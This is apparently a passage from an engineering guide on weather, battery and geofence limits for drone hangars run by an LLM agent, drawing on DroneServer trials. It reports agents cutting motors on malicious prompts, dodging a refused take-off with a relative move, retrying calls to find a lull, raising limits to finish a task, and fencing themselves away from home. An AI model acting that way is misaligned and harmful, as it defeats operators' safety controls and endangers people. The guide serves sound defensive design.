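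IEC 61511 calls for designers to identify states that are safe individually but create a new hazard when they occur at the same time. One of its examples is several vessels releasing gas to the same flare at once. On a drone site, a closed hangar is safe in high wind, and so is a drone that has turned back early. But if the wind rises during the fence inspection and both happen, the drone returns with a low battery to a closed hangar. The rule that keeps the hangar closed in high wind therefore needs an exception for a drone that is already in the air.

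## Which limits apply to a drone and its hangar, and how are the thresholds set?

The fence example uses 12 m/s as both the maker's wind rating and the gate's threshold. On a real site, the two should usually differ, and wind is only one of several limits.

### What the makers allow

The Chinese drone maker DJI sells the Dock 3 hangar for its Matrice 4D aircraft, and its *FAQ* gives Dock 3 a maximum wind of 12 m/s and a maximum rainfall of 2 mm/h. The flight manual for the older Dock 2 (DJI, 2024) rules out take-off and landing in winds above 8 m/s and any flight task below −20 °C. The dealer heliguy adds a rain limit for Dock 2 in *What is the maximum wind speed and rainfall*.

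DJI's *Matrice 30 Series User Manual* (2022) sets one wind limit for flight and a lower one for take-off and landing. DJI's *Specs* covers the hangar for that aircraft. In October 2026, DJI launched Dock 4, which works in colder weather (DJI, 2026). Skydio, an American competitor, describes its hangar in *Dock for X10D* (2025).

| Hangar and aircraft | Wind at take-off and landing | Operating temperature | Other limits |
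|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Dock 3, Matrice 4D | 12 m/s | Aircraft −20 to 50 °C, hangar −30 to 50 °C | 12 m/s wind in flight, 2 mm/h of rain, hangar altitude 4,500 m |
| DJI Dock 2, Matrice 3D | 8 m/s | Aircraft −20 to 45 °C, hangar −25 to 45 °C | 2 mm/h of rain |
| DJI Dock, Matrice 30 | 12 m/s | Aircraft −20 to 50 °C, hangar −35 to 50 °C | 15 m/s wind in flight, hangar altitude 4,000 m |
| DJI Dock 4, Matrice 5TD | 12 m/s | −40 to 50 °C | 12 m/s wind in flight |
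| Skydio Dock for X10D | 12 m/s | −20 to 50 °C | About 6 mm/h of rain in flight |

A limit copied from one of these rows into a gate can still be wrong, because the dock, aircraft and battery each have their own temperature range. Dock 3 works down to −30 °C, but its aircraft only works down to −20 °C. The aircraft works up to 50 °C, but DJI gives its battery a range of −20 to 45 °C. The gate should use the range that suits all three, −20 to 45 °C.

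The rain limits for Dock 3 also vary between documents. In the flight manual, DJI (2025) forbids flight when rainfall exceeds 100 mm in 24 hours, an average of about 4 mm/h, and elsewhere forbids operation in moderate rain, snow or fog. The 2 mm/h limit is safer to use in a gate, because a storm that drops 30 mm in one hour could stay within the daily limit while raining at 15 times the hourly one.

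Some limits apply to the hangar's other actions, such as swapping batteries. Hextronics makes a hangar that does this for DJI's Matrice 300. The company's *Operation limitations & Emergency Procedures* rules out flight in rain but also explains how to bring back a drone caught in it. The operator cancels the normal docking sequence so that the hangar shelters the drone without putting its wet battery into a charging slot. If an agent can request a battery swap, the gate needs to check that request too.

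### Why the limits exist

A drone with four propellers holds its position in wind by leaning into it, so that part of its thrust pushes against the wind. In the flight mode used with Dock 3, DJI limits the Matrice 4D to a tilt of 25°. If the drone keeps its height at that angle, the sideways force is about 47% of its weight (tan 25°). Air resistance grows with the square of wind speed, so it is 56% higher at 15 m/s than at 12 m/s. Once air resistance exceeds the available sideways force, the drone drifts downwind whatever the autopilot does. The drone also needs some force in reserve, which engineers call control authority, to handle gusts.

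A headwind can also stop a drone from getting home even when it is too weak to make the drone lose control. The Matrice 4D flies forward at up to 15 m/s in still air in the same mode. If that is also its top speed through moving air, a 12 m/s headwind reduces its ground speed to 3 m/s, and one kilometre takes about five and a half minutes instead of just over one. In *Weather and Drone Flying*, on the Hong Kong weather service's site, Yip (2022) warns that flying into a headwind near the drone's wind limit uses more energy, and that above the limit the pilot may lose control.

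Landing requires more precision than flying a route. Dock 3's drone finds the pad using corrected satellite positions and visual markers, and DJI gives its horizontal hovering accuracy as 10 cm in calm or breezy conditions. The hangar is less than 60 cm wide, excluding the positioning module on its side, and the drone is about 40 cm across without its propellers. That leaves roughly 10 cm on each side, and the autopilot has very little time to correct for a gust just above the pad. This is probably why the Matrice 30 has a lower wind limit for landing than for flight.

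Cold slows the chemical reactions in a lithium battery and raises its internal resistance, so its voltage drops further when the motors draw a heavy current. According to DJI, Dock 2's aircraft heats its battery when the battery is below 18 °C and will not take off until the battery reaches 10 °C. The heating stops after take-off, so a gate needs separate limits for the battery and the outside air. A heated hangar can keep the battery at 15 °C when it is −25 °C outside.

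Ice can form on propellers well above the drone's minimum operating temperature. It changes the blades' shape, which reduces lift and makes the motors work harder. In a winter guide for Dock 3, DJI (2026) associates icing with humid air below 5 °C, so a drone can ice up in fog at 2 °C and still pass its temperature check. An icing check has to combine temperature with humidity, and the operator has to choose the humidity threshold. The humidity sensor that DJI lists for Dock 3 is inside the cabin, so the operator also needs one outdoors. In low temperatures, DJI advises using the hangar's camera to check for frozen propellers.

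In hot weather, the motors, electronics and battery lose heat more slowly. The battery is also warm after a flight, and DJI allows charging only between 5 and 45 °C, so heat can delay the next flight even when the outside air is within the launch limit.

Altitude matters because propellers produce less thrust in thin air. At 4,500 m, air has about 63% of its density at sea level, so the propellers have to spin faster to hold the drone up, and less thrust is left for resisting gusts. DJI lists the Matrice 30's ceiling as 5,000 m with standard propellers and 7,000 m with a high-altitude set, so a technician who changes the propellers may also need to change the gate's configuration.

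### Ratings, legal limits and the operator's own limits

The figures in the table are ratings, which describe the conditions the maker designed the product for. Legal limits, such as the 120-metre height limit that Althobaiti and colleagues took from Australian rules, come from an aviation authority or from the operator's permit. Skydio notes that remote flights with its hangar need a waiver to go beyond the pilot's sight, even in good weather. A permit can also set a wind limit stricter than the maker's rating.

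Operators can then set stricter limits of their own, for example because a site is gusty or a fleet is old. For wind, the gate should use the lowest of the three:

threshold = min(rating, legal limit, operator's limit)

Suppose the wind rating is 12 m/s, the permit allows 11 and the operator has chosen 10 for the winter (the last two figures are invented). The gate refuses launches in wind above 10 m/s. If someone deletes the winter limit in April, the threshold rises to 11 rather than 12, because the permit still applies. This works only if the configuration stores the three values separately. For a minimum, such as the lowest safe temperature, the gate uses the highest value instead.

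### Turning a rating into a threshold

Wind speed changes from second to second, so a wind limit needs an averaging time. Meteorologists usually report the mean over ten minutes and define a gust as the highest three-second average. Over open land, gusts often reach about 1.5 times the mean. DJI's specifications give a limit of 12 m/s without an averaging time. If a gate compares a ten-minute mean with that limit, it could allow a drone to launch into gusts of 18 m/s.

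The cautious choice is to treat the rating as a limit on gusts, unless the maker confirms otherwise. The engineer then subtracts an allowance for the gauge's error and a margin for the wind rising during the flight:

gust threshold = R − e − m

The gust threshold is R − e − m, where R is the drone's wind rating, e is the sensor error and m is the margin. With R = 12 m/s and invented values of 0.5 m/s for both e and m, the gate should refuse launches when gusts exceed 11 m/s. If the gauge reports only ten-minute means, the engineer also divides by the ratio of gust to mean. A ratio of 1.5 gives a threshold of about 7.3 m/s for the mean wind. A longer flight needs a larger margin because the wind has more time to rise.

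Strict thresholds cost flying time. Wind engineers often estimate how frequently the wind exceeds a speed U with the Rayleigh distribution:

P(wind > U) = exp[−(π/4)(U/ū)²]

Here ū is the site's long-term average wind speed. At a site averaging 5 m/s, the mean wind exceeds 12 m/s about 1% of the time, 8 m/s about 13% of the time and 7.3 m/s about 19% of the time. An operator who loses a fifth of flying hours will be tempted to switch the check off, so it is worth asking the maker what the wind rating means and buying a gauge that records gusts.

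### Separate values for refusing and allowing

A gate with a single threshold can switch back and forth every few seconds. Thermostats avoid this by using two. According to DJI, Dock 3 starts cooling the aircraft's battery when it goes above 35 °C and stops when it falls below 30 °C. This gap, called hysteresis, keeps the air conditioner from repeatedly switching on and off. Dock 2's cold limit has no such gap, since DJI blocks take-off below −20 °C and resumes flights above the same value. The missing gap matters less here than it would for wind, because air temperature changes slowly.

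The gate might refuse launches once a wind reading exceeds 12 m/s, and allow them again only after every reading has stayed below a reset value of 10 m/s for ten minutes. If the gauge reads 12.4 m/s at 14:00 and 11 m/s at 14:03, a gate with only the 12 m/s threshold would allow the fence inspection at 14:03, but this gate would still refuse it. If the wind drops below 10 m/s at 14:08 and stays there, the gate allows launches again at 14:18. A single reading of 10.5 m/s at 14:15 would restart the ten minutes. Subtracting the 1 m/s allowance for error and margin lowers the two values to 11 and 9 m/s.

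The reset value is especially useful with an agent, because an agent can easily keep repeating a refused call, and the reset value stops this from working. Suppose the wind is dangerous overall, but one reading in five falls below the threshold. If the readings are independent, an agent that tries ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ chance, or about 89%, of getting a launch through a gate with only one threshold. Readings taken seconds apart are not independent, but an agent that kept trying would still find a lull.

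A ten-minute reset may be too long for some sites. Skydio advertises a launch time of 20 seconds, and a police or fire service that bought a hangar for its fast launches might prefer a three-minute reset with a lower threshold.

### The wind is stronger higher up

Friction with the ground slows the wind, so a gauge on or near a hangar usually shows less wind than the drone will meet. Engineers often estimate the difference with a power law:

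u(z) = u_ref × (z / z_ref)^(1/7)

Here u_ref is the wind speed at the gauge, z_ref is the gauge's height and u(z) is the estimated wind speed at height z. If a gauge 2 m above the ground reads 9 m/s, the estimate at 100 m is 9 × 50^(1/7), or about 15.7 m/s. The launch passes a 12 m/s check at the hangar, but the estimated wind at 100 m exceeds the in-flight limits of both the Matrice 4D and the Matrice 30.

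| Flight height | Estimated wind when the gauge reads 9 m/s | Highest gauge reading for 12 m/s at flight height |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 12.5 m/s | 8.6 m/s |
| 40 m | 13.8 m/s | 7.8 m/s |
| 60 m | 14.6 m/s | 7.4 m/s |
| 100 m | 15.7 m/s | 6.9 m/s |

The earlier fence inspection, which the gate accepted at 8 m/s, would therefore be slightly over the limit at 40 m. At 10 m, the estimate is 10.1 m/s. The gate can therefore refuse a high route and accept a low one in the same weather, and the model can plan the low one.

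The gate should take the height from the stored mission instead of the model's tool call, and it should also check the drone's return height. A fence inspection at 10 m with a return height of 60 m has to pass the check for 60 m. DJI warns in its winter guide that a drone returning too high may meet headwinds and run out of power before it reaches the hangar, and advises a lower return height where that is safe. DJI says Dock 4's aircraft descends by itself if the wind rises sharply on the way back.

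The power law is only a rough guide. Its exponent of 1/7 is an empirical fit to average winds over open, fairly flat land, mostly at heights of 10 m and above. The exponent is closer to 0.1 over open water and can exceed 0.25 over suburbs or woodland, or on a clear night when the air near the ground is cold and still. For the reading of 9 m/s at 2 m, exponents from 0.1 to 0.25 give 13 to 24 m/s at 100 m. The whole range is above 12 m/s, so the warning is still sound.

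The power law is least reliable near the ground. A hedge, a parked van or the hangar itself can shelter a gauge at 2 m or funnel wind towards it. Meteorologists often prefer a logarithmic formula at these heights, which for short grass gives 17.4 m/s at 100 m instead of 15.7. The gauge built into Dock 3 is even lower, as DJI lists the closed hangar's height as 77 cm including the gauge. The power law would double its reading to estimate the wind at 100 m, which is hardly better than a guess.

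A gauge on a 10 m mast, the standard height for weather stations, gives a reading closer to the wind speed at 100 m. With the same range of exponents, the wind at 100 m is 1.3 to 1.8 times the reading at 10 m, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 times the reading at 2 m. The operator can improve the estimate further by fitting an exponent to the site, using the gauge readings and the wind speeds that the aircraft reports during flights on calmer days.

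In the Dock 3 manual, DJI warns that wind speed and direction may change significantly as the aircraft climbs, and advises flying with caution when the wind reading is close to the limit. A gate needs a numeric limit, so the engineer has to turn this advice for pilots into a lower wind threshold for higher flights.

### Gauges and forecasts

A gauge measures the wind at one place now, but a launch decision also depends on the wind along the route over the next half hour or more. A forecast covers that period, and many weather services include winds at heights of 80 or 100 m. Because a forecast averages over an area that may be several kilometres across, it can miss a gap between two buildings where the wind speeds up. It can also mistime a storm's arrival by an hour.

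DJI's management software has a setting called "Prevent Flight Using Weather Forecast Data", which grounds flights when the wind exceeds the aircraft's rating or other conditions are unsuitable. In its winter guide, DJI recommends turning it on. The setting can prevent flights in strong wind that a sheltered gauge would miss.

A custom gate should allow a launch only if the gauge reading and the forecast are both within limits. If the gauge reads 6 m/s but the forecast for the next hour is 14 m/s at 100 m, the gate refuses the high route. If the gauge reads 13 m/s and the forecast is 7 m/s, it also refuses, because a calmer forecast doesn't make the current wind safe. The gate should fetch the forecast itself, as it does the gauge reading, and check when the weather service issued it.

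Using two sources also helps with the shared-gauge problem, because a jammed gauge on the hangar doesn't directly affect a regional forecast. But the forecast is too coarse to replace a second gauge. It may show 9 m/s for the district while the wind at the hangar is 13 m/s, and if the gauge has jammed at a low reading, both checks will pass.

Local sensors can also give false alarms. DJI warns that vibration from a nearby railway can make Dock 3's rain gauge report rain when there is none. A false alarm only delays the fence inspection, but an operator who sees one with every passing train may start to ignore real alarms. Moving the hangar away from the track prevents these false alarms without loosening the rain limit.

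## Where between the model and the motors should each limit be enforced?

An engineer can put a wind limit in the tool server, the fleet-management software, the hangar's firmware, the autopilot or a piece of hardware. As a rule, each limit belongs in whichever of these can measure the condition and is closest to the motors, with a stricter copy in the tool server.

| Place | What it can measure | How fast it acts | If the network fails | Who can change the limit |
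|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Anything the builder connects, such as gauges, forecasts and stored routes | Milliseconds, plus sensor and network delays | Works only if it runs on site | Whoever administers the server |
| Fleet-management software | Forecasts, and whatever the hangar and drone report | Depends on the network | Stops working if it runs in the cloud | Project administrators |
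| Hangar firmware | Weather at the hangar, cover position, battery charge | Before each task | Keeps working | Mostly the maker |
| Autopilot | Position, height, battery, tilt and sometimes wind | Many times a second | Keeps working | Anyone who can write its parameters |
| Hardware | One simple condition, such as a pressed button | Almost at once | Keeps working | Someone on site with tools |

### The tool server and the fleet software

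The tool server can combine the stored route, the gauge reading and the forecast, so it is the natural place for a wind threshold that depends on flight height. Ramos Silva and Burke programmed DroneServer to send a drone home when its battery falls to 25% and to land it at 10%, without involving the model. They left the autopilot to handle a lost link, since a server can't send commands to the aircraft when the link is down.

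FlightHub 2 is DJI's cloud platform for planning flights and managing hangars. The forecast setting that DJI recommends for winter has to be turned on in each FlightHub 2 project. In its Dock 2 guidebook, DJI recommends enabling both a weather restriction and a separate option to include the forecast, so an operator should check that both are on in every new project.

According to FlytBase's *Failsafes*, an operator using its fleet software can set wind-speed and rain triggers and choose what the drone does for each. The operator can change these settings only while the drone is online, so someone who tightens the wind limit across a fleet has to return later to any drone that was offline.

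DJI's hangars also work with other companies' cloud platforms, so a custom tool server may send tasks straight to the hangar instead of through FlightHub 2, DJI's fleet software. FlightHub 2's weather settings probably don't apply to those tasks.

DJI's *Wayline Management* documents the message that starts such a task ("wayline" is DJI's word for a flight route). The sender can set a minimum battery charge, a time window and a return height, but the message has no field for wind, rain or temperature. The hangar applies the battery minimum to conditional tasks, which wait until the drone is ready, but ignores it for immediate and timed ones. An optional "pre-check for flight safety", off by default, compares the hangar's flight-area file with the cloud copy and does not check the weather.

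The same interface accepts any return height from 20 to 1,500 metres, and it has a command that cancels a return and leaves the aircraft hovering. The tool server should take the return height from its own configuration and keep the cancel command out of the agent's tools.

DJI also has a chat assistant called Copilot, which can turn a plain sentence into a flight route. DJI Enterprise's *DJI FlightHub 2 Update* (2026) tells operators to review eight items by hand, including the weather, before flying such a route. Like any confirmation step, this review depends on the operator doing it properly.

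### What the hangar refuses

The hangar can refuse a task that every program above it has accepted. DJI's list of error codes defines 514135 as "Unable to perform task. Wind speed too high," but the entry doesn't give a wind speed. DroneDeploy, which sells drone-mapping software, puts the limit at 12 m/s in its guide to DJI Dock errors. But Dock 2 has a take-off limit of 8 m/s, so the figure probably varies by model, and a builder should confirm it for the hangar on site.

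DJI lists several other refusals:

- Code 514134 is for heavy rain.
- Code 514137 is for air below −20 °C.
- Code 514173 is for moderate or heavier rain below 5 °C, which could freeze the propellers.
- Code 514103 is for a battery below 30%.
- Code 514144 is for a cover that is open or not fully closed.

The combined cold-and-rain check misses icing in fog, and none of the weather codes covers hot air, so the tool server has to check for both.

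The hangar's checks are harder for an agent to bypass than a setting in the cloud. DJI groups the weather codes with dock faults such as a jammed cover, which suggests that the hangar itself checks the weather. The task message has no field that would let an agent loosen these checks.

DJI's system also responds to wind during a flight. In release notes for the first DJI Dock, DJI says the aircraft returns home if the wind is too strong. The error list includes a code for a task that ended this way. The aircraft also returns immediately if the hangar loses its network connection, and DroneDeploy says users cannot disable this behaviour.

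DJI also lists an error for a task that timed out with the aircraft lost or unable to land, because the cover was closed or the positioning rods had moved. A rule that keeps the cover closed in high wind therefore needs the exception for returning drones.

### Limits in the autopilot

The autopilot can act without the network, the hangar or the tool server, so it is a good place to enforce limits that apply throughout a flight. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes the following settings.

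| Purpose | PX4 parameter | Default or key value |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to high wind in flight | `COM_WIND_MAX`, `COM_WIND_MAX_ACT` | The default action is none |
| Refuse to arm with a low battery | `COM_ARM_BAT_MIN` | −1, which uses the critical level in `BAT_CRIT_THR` |
| Return or land with a low battery | `COM_LOW_BAT_ACT` | PX4 recommends option 3, which returns at the critical level and lands at the emergency level |
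| Limit distance and height | `GF_MAX_HOR_DIST`, `GF_MAX_VER_DIST`, `GF_ACTION` | A distance or height of 0 turns that limit off |
| Act before the drone reaches the boundary | `GF_CONT_H_MARGIN` | 0, which turns this off |
| Limit flight time | `COM_FLT_TIME_MAX` | −1, which turns this off |
| Ask another system before arming | `COM_ARM_AUTH_REQ` | 0, which turns this off |

An engineer could set `COM_WIND_MAX` to 12 m/s, leave the action at its default and get no response to a 13 m/s wind. Even with an action selected, this trip is for a drone in flight and doesn't replace the launch check. Aircraft makers can set their own trips. For example, DeltaQuad's *High Wind Failsafe Trigger* describes one at 14 m/s that makes the aircraft return or land.

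Battery protection can also be missing without anyone noticing. PX4 can send a drone home when its remaining flight time falls to the time needed for the return. For batteries that PX4 measures itself, this function needs the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. If nobody enters it, the function never triggers and gives no warning, according to PX4's documentation. The drone is then protected only by fixed battery-level thresholds, which don't account for its distance from home.

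PX4's ordinary geofence acts after the drone has crossed the boundary. Version 2.0 adds an inner boundary where the drone can stop first. For a multicopter, PX4 sets the minimum gap between the two at the nominal stopping distance:

d = v² / 2a

Here v is the maximum speed and a is the horizontal deceleration. With example values of 12 m/s for v and 3 m/s² for a, the gap must be at least 24 metres. PX4 advises a larger gap to allow for a tailwind, position errors and delays in the aircraft's response.

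When the last parameter in the table, `COM_ARM_AUTH_REQ`, is enabled, the autopilot needs permission from another MAVLink system before it arms. An engineer could use this to put a wind permissive beneath the tool server. The other system could be a small program with its own wind gauge, running separately from the tool server. The engineer should test that the drone stays disarmed if this program crashes.

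ArduPilot also has pre-arm checks, battery failsafes and a geofence, but its parameter names differ. Setting `FENCE_ENABLE` to 0 turns its geofence off. Ramos Silva and Burke note that PX4 uses `GF_` parameters instead, so a tool server that checks only `FENCE_ENABLE` can't confirm that a PX4 drone has a working boundary.

An agent might also interrupt a failsafe after it has started. PX4 normally makes the drone hold its position briefly before most failsafe actions, so that a person can override the action by changing the flight mode by radio or from a ground station. The tool server sends the same kinds of commands as a ground station, so an agent with a tool for changing modes could cancel a return in high wind. The gate should refuse mode changes from the agent while a failsafe is active.

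### Stop buttons and manual control

DJI's hangars have an emergency-stop button. If someone presses it before a flight, the hangar rejects tasks until the button is released. If someone presses it during a flight, the drone flies to an alternate landing site, according to DJI's error list, so the operator has to choose that site in advance and keep it clear. The hangar also rejects tasks while it is in on-site debugging mode, which helps protect a technician working beside the propellers.

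A pilot's radio can have both a return switch and a kill switch. The kill switch stops every motor, so it is only for cases where a fall would do less harm than continued flight. On a drone running PX4, the motors restart if the pilot reverses the kill switch within five seconds.

A pilot with a remote controller can also take over a drone that a DJI hangar is controlling. DJI lists one error for a task that stopped because of such a takeover, and another for a task that couldn't start because the controller had locked the aircraft. The remote controller works only within radio range. In the fence example, the operator may be in another town and would have to use the FlightHub 2 console, which needs the network. If the network fails at a site with no pilot nearby, nobody can take over manually, and the site depends on the autopilot to bring the drone home.

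Ramos Silva and Burke kept the human stop and radio takeover independent of the model. In their real flights, the drone flew inside a netted cage, and a safety pilot holding the radio could override the agent.

The builder of a custom hangar could also wire in a wind switch that opens a circuit above a fixed wind speed. The switch should cut the permission to launch instead of the power to the cover, because it can't detect whether a drone is waiting to land. Someone has to visit the site to change the speed setting, which is inconvenient for seasonal limits but suits a final limit near the maker's rating.

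### Who may change a threshold

Most of these limits are settings, so an agent with an engineer's credentials could change them as easily as the engineer could. It might do this without any hostile instruction. For example, if a height limit blocks its route while it is inspecting the fence, it might raise the limit to finish the job.

DroneServer's extra confirmation for safety-relevant settings doesn't reliably prevent this, because the server sends the required token to the model in its reply. Ramos Silva and Burke found in simulations that some models given malicious instructions completed the same step and cut the motors. They suggest a second step outside the agent's channel as future work. The simplest way to protect thresholds is to give the agent no tool that can write them.

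On a drone site, the network must block every route to the autopilot except those from the tool server and the operator's own ground station. Before they secured their system, Ramos Silva and Burke found that their PX4 simulator accepted commands from the open internet. They also found that ports opened by Docker, a common tool for packaging software, could bypass the computer's firewall. An agent that can run shell commands might use an open port to write an autopilot parameter without calling the tool server.

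On a DJI site, account permissions matter as much as the network, because a FlightHub 2 user who has switched the aircraft on through remote debugging can change its maximum height, maximum distance and obstacle sensing. Administrators can adjust each member's role, according to DJI's guidebook. An agent that only writes inspection reports needs only the role that, according to heliguy, gives access to flight data without control of the drone. If the agent also launches flights, the tool server should hold the DJI credentials and keep them from the model.

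The operator should name one person responsible for the thresholds. That person can reasonably lower a wind limit alone, because the worst result is a missed flight. Raising it should require a second person's approval, and nobody should be able to raise it above the rating or the legal limit. Both people should log in to the gate's configuration with accounts the agent can't use, from a computer that doesn't run the agent. The agent may draft a request for a higher limit, but a message in its chat should never count as approval.

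Each change needs a record of the old and new values, the time, the reason, the people who made and approved it, and an expiry date if it is temporary. For the winter wind limit, the record would show that the operator's limit changed from none to 10 m/s in November and that the new limit expires at the end of March. Anyone investigating a January launch can then see which limit applied.

DroneServer's log is a useful model for logging the gate's decisions. It records every decision, including refusals, leaves out secret keys and allows new entries only at the end. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge that the log is unsigned, so someone who controls the server could alter it undetected. Copying each entry to another machine as it arrives would make this harder. DJI Enterprise says FlightHub 2 records each stage of an automated workflow, but that log does not replace a record of who changed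 the workflow's limits.

The gate should also read the autopilot's safety parameters before each launch and block the launch if they differ from the approved values. This would catch a geofence that a technician turned off for a test and forgot to restore. After an approved change to the boundary, the operator should upload the route again, because PX4 doesn't immediately recheck a stored mission against new geofence settings.

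### Why the tool server should repeat a firmware limit

It is worth repeating a firmware check in the tool server because the firmware check may be disabled, and because many firmware limits act later than they should. Before the drone takes off, the tool server can reject a route that crosses the boundary. Ramos Silva and Burke's server checks whole missions like this before it uploads them. Theduplicate check does take extra work, and the two values can stop matching.

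The firmware also doesn't account for the site's own rules. A hangar that refuses tasks in wind above 12 m/s will accept one at 11.5 m/s, even if the permit sets a limit of 11 m/s or the route climbs into stronger wind. The tool server can apply the lower limit and report the wind reading to the agent, whereas DJI's high-wind message only advises trying again later.

With the stricter threshold in the tool server, the hangar should rarely refuse a launch for wind. If the hangar returns 514135 after the gate has accepted a call, either the wind has risen or a reading or setting is wrong. The operator should treat a repeated mismatch as a fault and stop launches until someone has compared the gauges. The comparison is useful only if the two checks use separate gauges.

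The firmware check is still necessary because the tool server may have a bug, or someone may launch the drone without using it. The table below shows where to enforce each limit on this basis. The functions available depend on the hangar and the autopilot, so the engineer has to confirm that each one exists and is turned on.

| Limit | Lower-level check before take-off | What the tool server adds | Protection in flight |
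|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | Hangar firmware, or an outside system that authorises arming | Gust threshold, forecast and correction for flight height | Autopilot |
| Temperature | Hangar firmware for cold air | Heat, battery temperature and icing rules | Autopilot, through its battery failsafes |
| Rain | Hangar firmware | Forecast and any stricter site limit | Fleet software or tool server, while the link works |
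| Battery | Hangar firmware and the autopilot's arming check | Enough charge for the route, the return and a reserve | Autopilot |
| Altitude | Autopilot's height limit | Check of the whole route and the return height | Autopilot |
| Boundary | Autopilot's geofence | Check of the whole route against a separate boundary | Autopilot, with an inner boundary where available |
| Hangar cover | Hangar firmware and its cover sensor | No take-off command until the hangar reports the cover fully open | Hangar firmware keeps it open for landing, with an alternate site as backup |

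## How does the gate check a tool call?

Ramos Silva and Burke treat the model as an untrusted commander because it may make a mistake or follow instructions planted by someone else. DroneServer therefore puts every tool call through the same steps in the same order.

| Step | What the server does | What this stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authenticate | Identifies the program that sent the call | Calls from unknown programs |
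| 2. Check state | Looks up the aircraft's current state | Launches and new movements when the state is unknown |
| 3. Classify | Assigns a severity tier | Dangerous calls passing as routine ones |
| 4. Authorise | Compares the call with the sender's permissions | A program with read-only access flying the drone |
| 5. Limit the rate | Counts recent calls | An agent repeating a call in a loop |
| 6. Verify confirmation | Requires a valid token for critical calls | Critical calls made by accident |
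| 7. Check bounds | Tests altitude, speed and coordinates | A climb to 5,000 metres |
| 8. Check geofence | Tests the target or the whole route | A flight 50 km away |
| 9. Check preconditions | Tests whether the action suits the current state | Taking off when already in the air |
| 10. Execute | Sends the command to the autopilot | |
| 11. Record | Logs the call and the decision | Decisions that nobody can trace later |

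A call that fails any of the first nine steps never reaches the autopilot, but the server still logs it.

### Severity and confirmation

A call's severity can depend on the state of the aircraft. Disarming a drone on the ground is routine, but disarming it in the air makes it fall, so DroneServer treats the second case as critical. Clearing a geofence in flight and erasing all flight logs are also critical. Some calls are critical in any state, such as cutting the motors or opening a command shell on the aircraft.

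The server answers a critical call with a plain statement of what the action will do and a token, which is a code that soon expires. The agent must then resend the call with the token. Each token works once and only for its own call, so a model can't invent one or reuse an old one. Because the model can read the token, this step catches mistakes but doesn't stop a model that persists with the action.

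The gate checks bounds and the geofence after the confirmation, so a valid token can't bypass those checks. It should check the wind after the confirmation too, so that no token can waive the wind limit and the gate doesn't rely on a two-minute-old reading when an operator takes two minutes to confirm a launch.

DroneServer keeps its tokens in the memory of a single process, so several copies of the server would need a shared store to accept each other's tokens.

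Emergency calls to land or return home need no token and have no rate limit, because a delay could cause a crash. In an early version of DroneServer, the emergency-stop tool had a mode that cut the motors without a token, although the separate tool for cutting the motors required one. In one simulated trial, GPT-5.2 refused every part of a malicious prompt and then used the emergency stop to cut the motors. Ramos Silva and Burke have since made that mode require a token. A builder should classify calls by their physical effect, regardless of the tools' names.

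If the aircraft's state is unknown or out of date, DroneServer still accepts commands to land, hold position or return home. It rejects commands to arm, take off or start a new movement until it receives current data.

### Attaching the gate to every tool

When a tool server starts, it registers each tool by linking a function in the code to a name that agents can call. DroneServer wraps each function in the gate's checks during registration, so agents can only call the wrapped version. Tools added later get the same checks automatically, so a programmer can't forget to include them.

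The programmer could still forget to write rules for the new tool, and the gate would have little to check. Ramos Silva and Burke guard against this with an automated test. It fails unless every tool that can change something has an entry in the rule table or a written reason for its exemption.

If the gate crashes while checking a call, DroneServer blocks the call and logs the fault separately, so an engineer can tell a broken check from an ordinary refusal.

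### Adding the wind check

Ramos Silva and Burke describe no wind check, but one would fit among the preconditions in step 9. This pseudocode shows a simple version for the fence inspection:

```python
def check_wind(mission_id):
    mission = stored_missions[mission_id]
    height = max(mission.highest_point, mission.return_height)
    limit = config.gust_limit_at_gauge(height)

    reading = gauge.read()
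    age = clock.now() - reading.measured_at

    if not (0 <= age <= config.max_reading_age):
        return refusal("wind.reading_age", age, config.max_reading_age)
    if not (reading.gust <= limit):
        return refusal("wind.launch_limit", reading.gust, limit)
    return ALLOW

def launch_drone(drone, mission_id):
    result = check_wind(mission_id)
    if result is not ALLOW:
        return result

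    hangar.open_lid_and_wait()

    result = check_wind(mission_id)        # conditions may have changed
    if result is not ALLOW:
        hangar.close_lid()
        return result

    autopilot.arm_and_take_off(drone, mission_id)
    return accepted("take-off started")
```

The model supplies only the names of the drone and the mission. The gate gets the wind from the gauge, the height from the stored mission and the limit from a configuration file that the agent can't edit.

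The gate should measure a reading's age from when the gauge measured the wind, because software between the gauge and the gate may pass on an old value as if it were new. The maximum age might be ten seconds for a gauge that reports every second. The code also rejects a reading with a negative age, which would mean the gauge's clock is ahead of the gate's. Without that test, if a gauge's clock was an hour fast and the gauge stopped working, its last reading would still pass the age check an hour later.

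The launch goes ahead only if the check returns `ALLOW`, so if a programmer adds a branch that returns nothing, the drone stays in the hangar. A full version would also apply the ten-minute reset rule, check the forecast and close the lid after any other fault.

The first check gives the agent a quick answer and avoids opening the hangar unnecessarily. The second check matters more for safety, because the wind can rise while the lid opens or the hangar warms a cold battery. It should come just before the motors arm. PX4 disarms a drone that hasn't taken off within about ten seconds of arming, so the code should arm and take off in one step instead of waiting for the model to make two separate calls.

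An approval should also expire. During their real flights, Ramos Silva and Burke added a watchdog that cancels a launch if the drone stays on the ground too long. It cancelled one launch 40 seconds after the go-ahead, when the model still hadn't got the drone into the air.

On a DJI hangar, the cover opens as part of the flight task, so a custom gate probably can't make its second check between the cover opening and take-off. It can check the wind just before sending the task, and then has to rely on the hangar's own weather check. For a flight planned for four o'clock, the tool server should hold the task until four, check the wind, and then send the task for immediate execution, because if it sent a timed task in the morning, its wind check would be hours old at launch.

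The wind check has to cover more than the take-off tool. In one of the real flights, the server refused the model's take-off call when the drone was already armed and at low altitude, and the model used a relative-move command to climb instead.

### Designing the tools

A well-chosen set of tools leaves the gate less to check. Raw MAVLink messages are too low-level for a model, so DroneServer mostly offers commands such as "take off" or "go to this location". Its 98 tools cover almost everything the underlying software library can do, but models chose only 58 of them in the scored trials. A site that only inspects fences could need only a few, such as those for listing stored missions, reading the weather, launching, rescheduling and calling the drone home.

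Ramos Silva and Burke split a tool in two when its uses differ in risk. Setting a geofence and clearing one are separate tools, so the server can apply stricter rules to clearing. They combine tools that only read data, and they cover 36 camera functions with six tools.

Setting a boundary can cause trouble too. In one simulated trial, the model GLM-4.7-flash flew a drone to a hospital, then drew and switched on a new geofence around it. The server then refused every command that would have brought the drone home. An agent that inspects fences doesn't need to set or clear boundaries, so its tool list should exclude those tools and any others that edit a limit.

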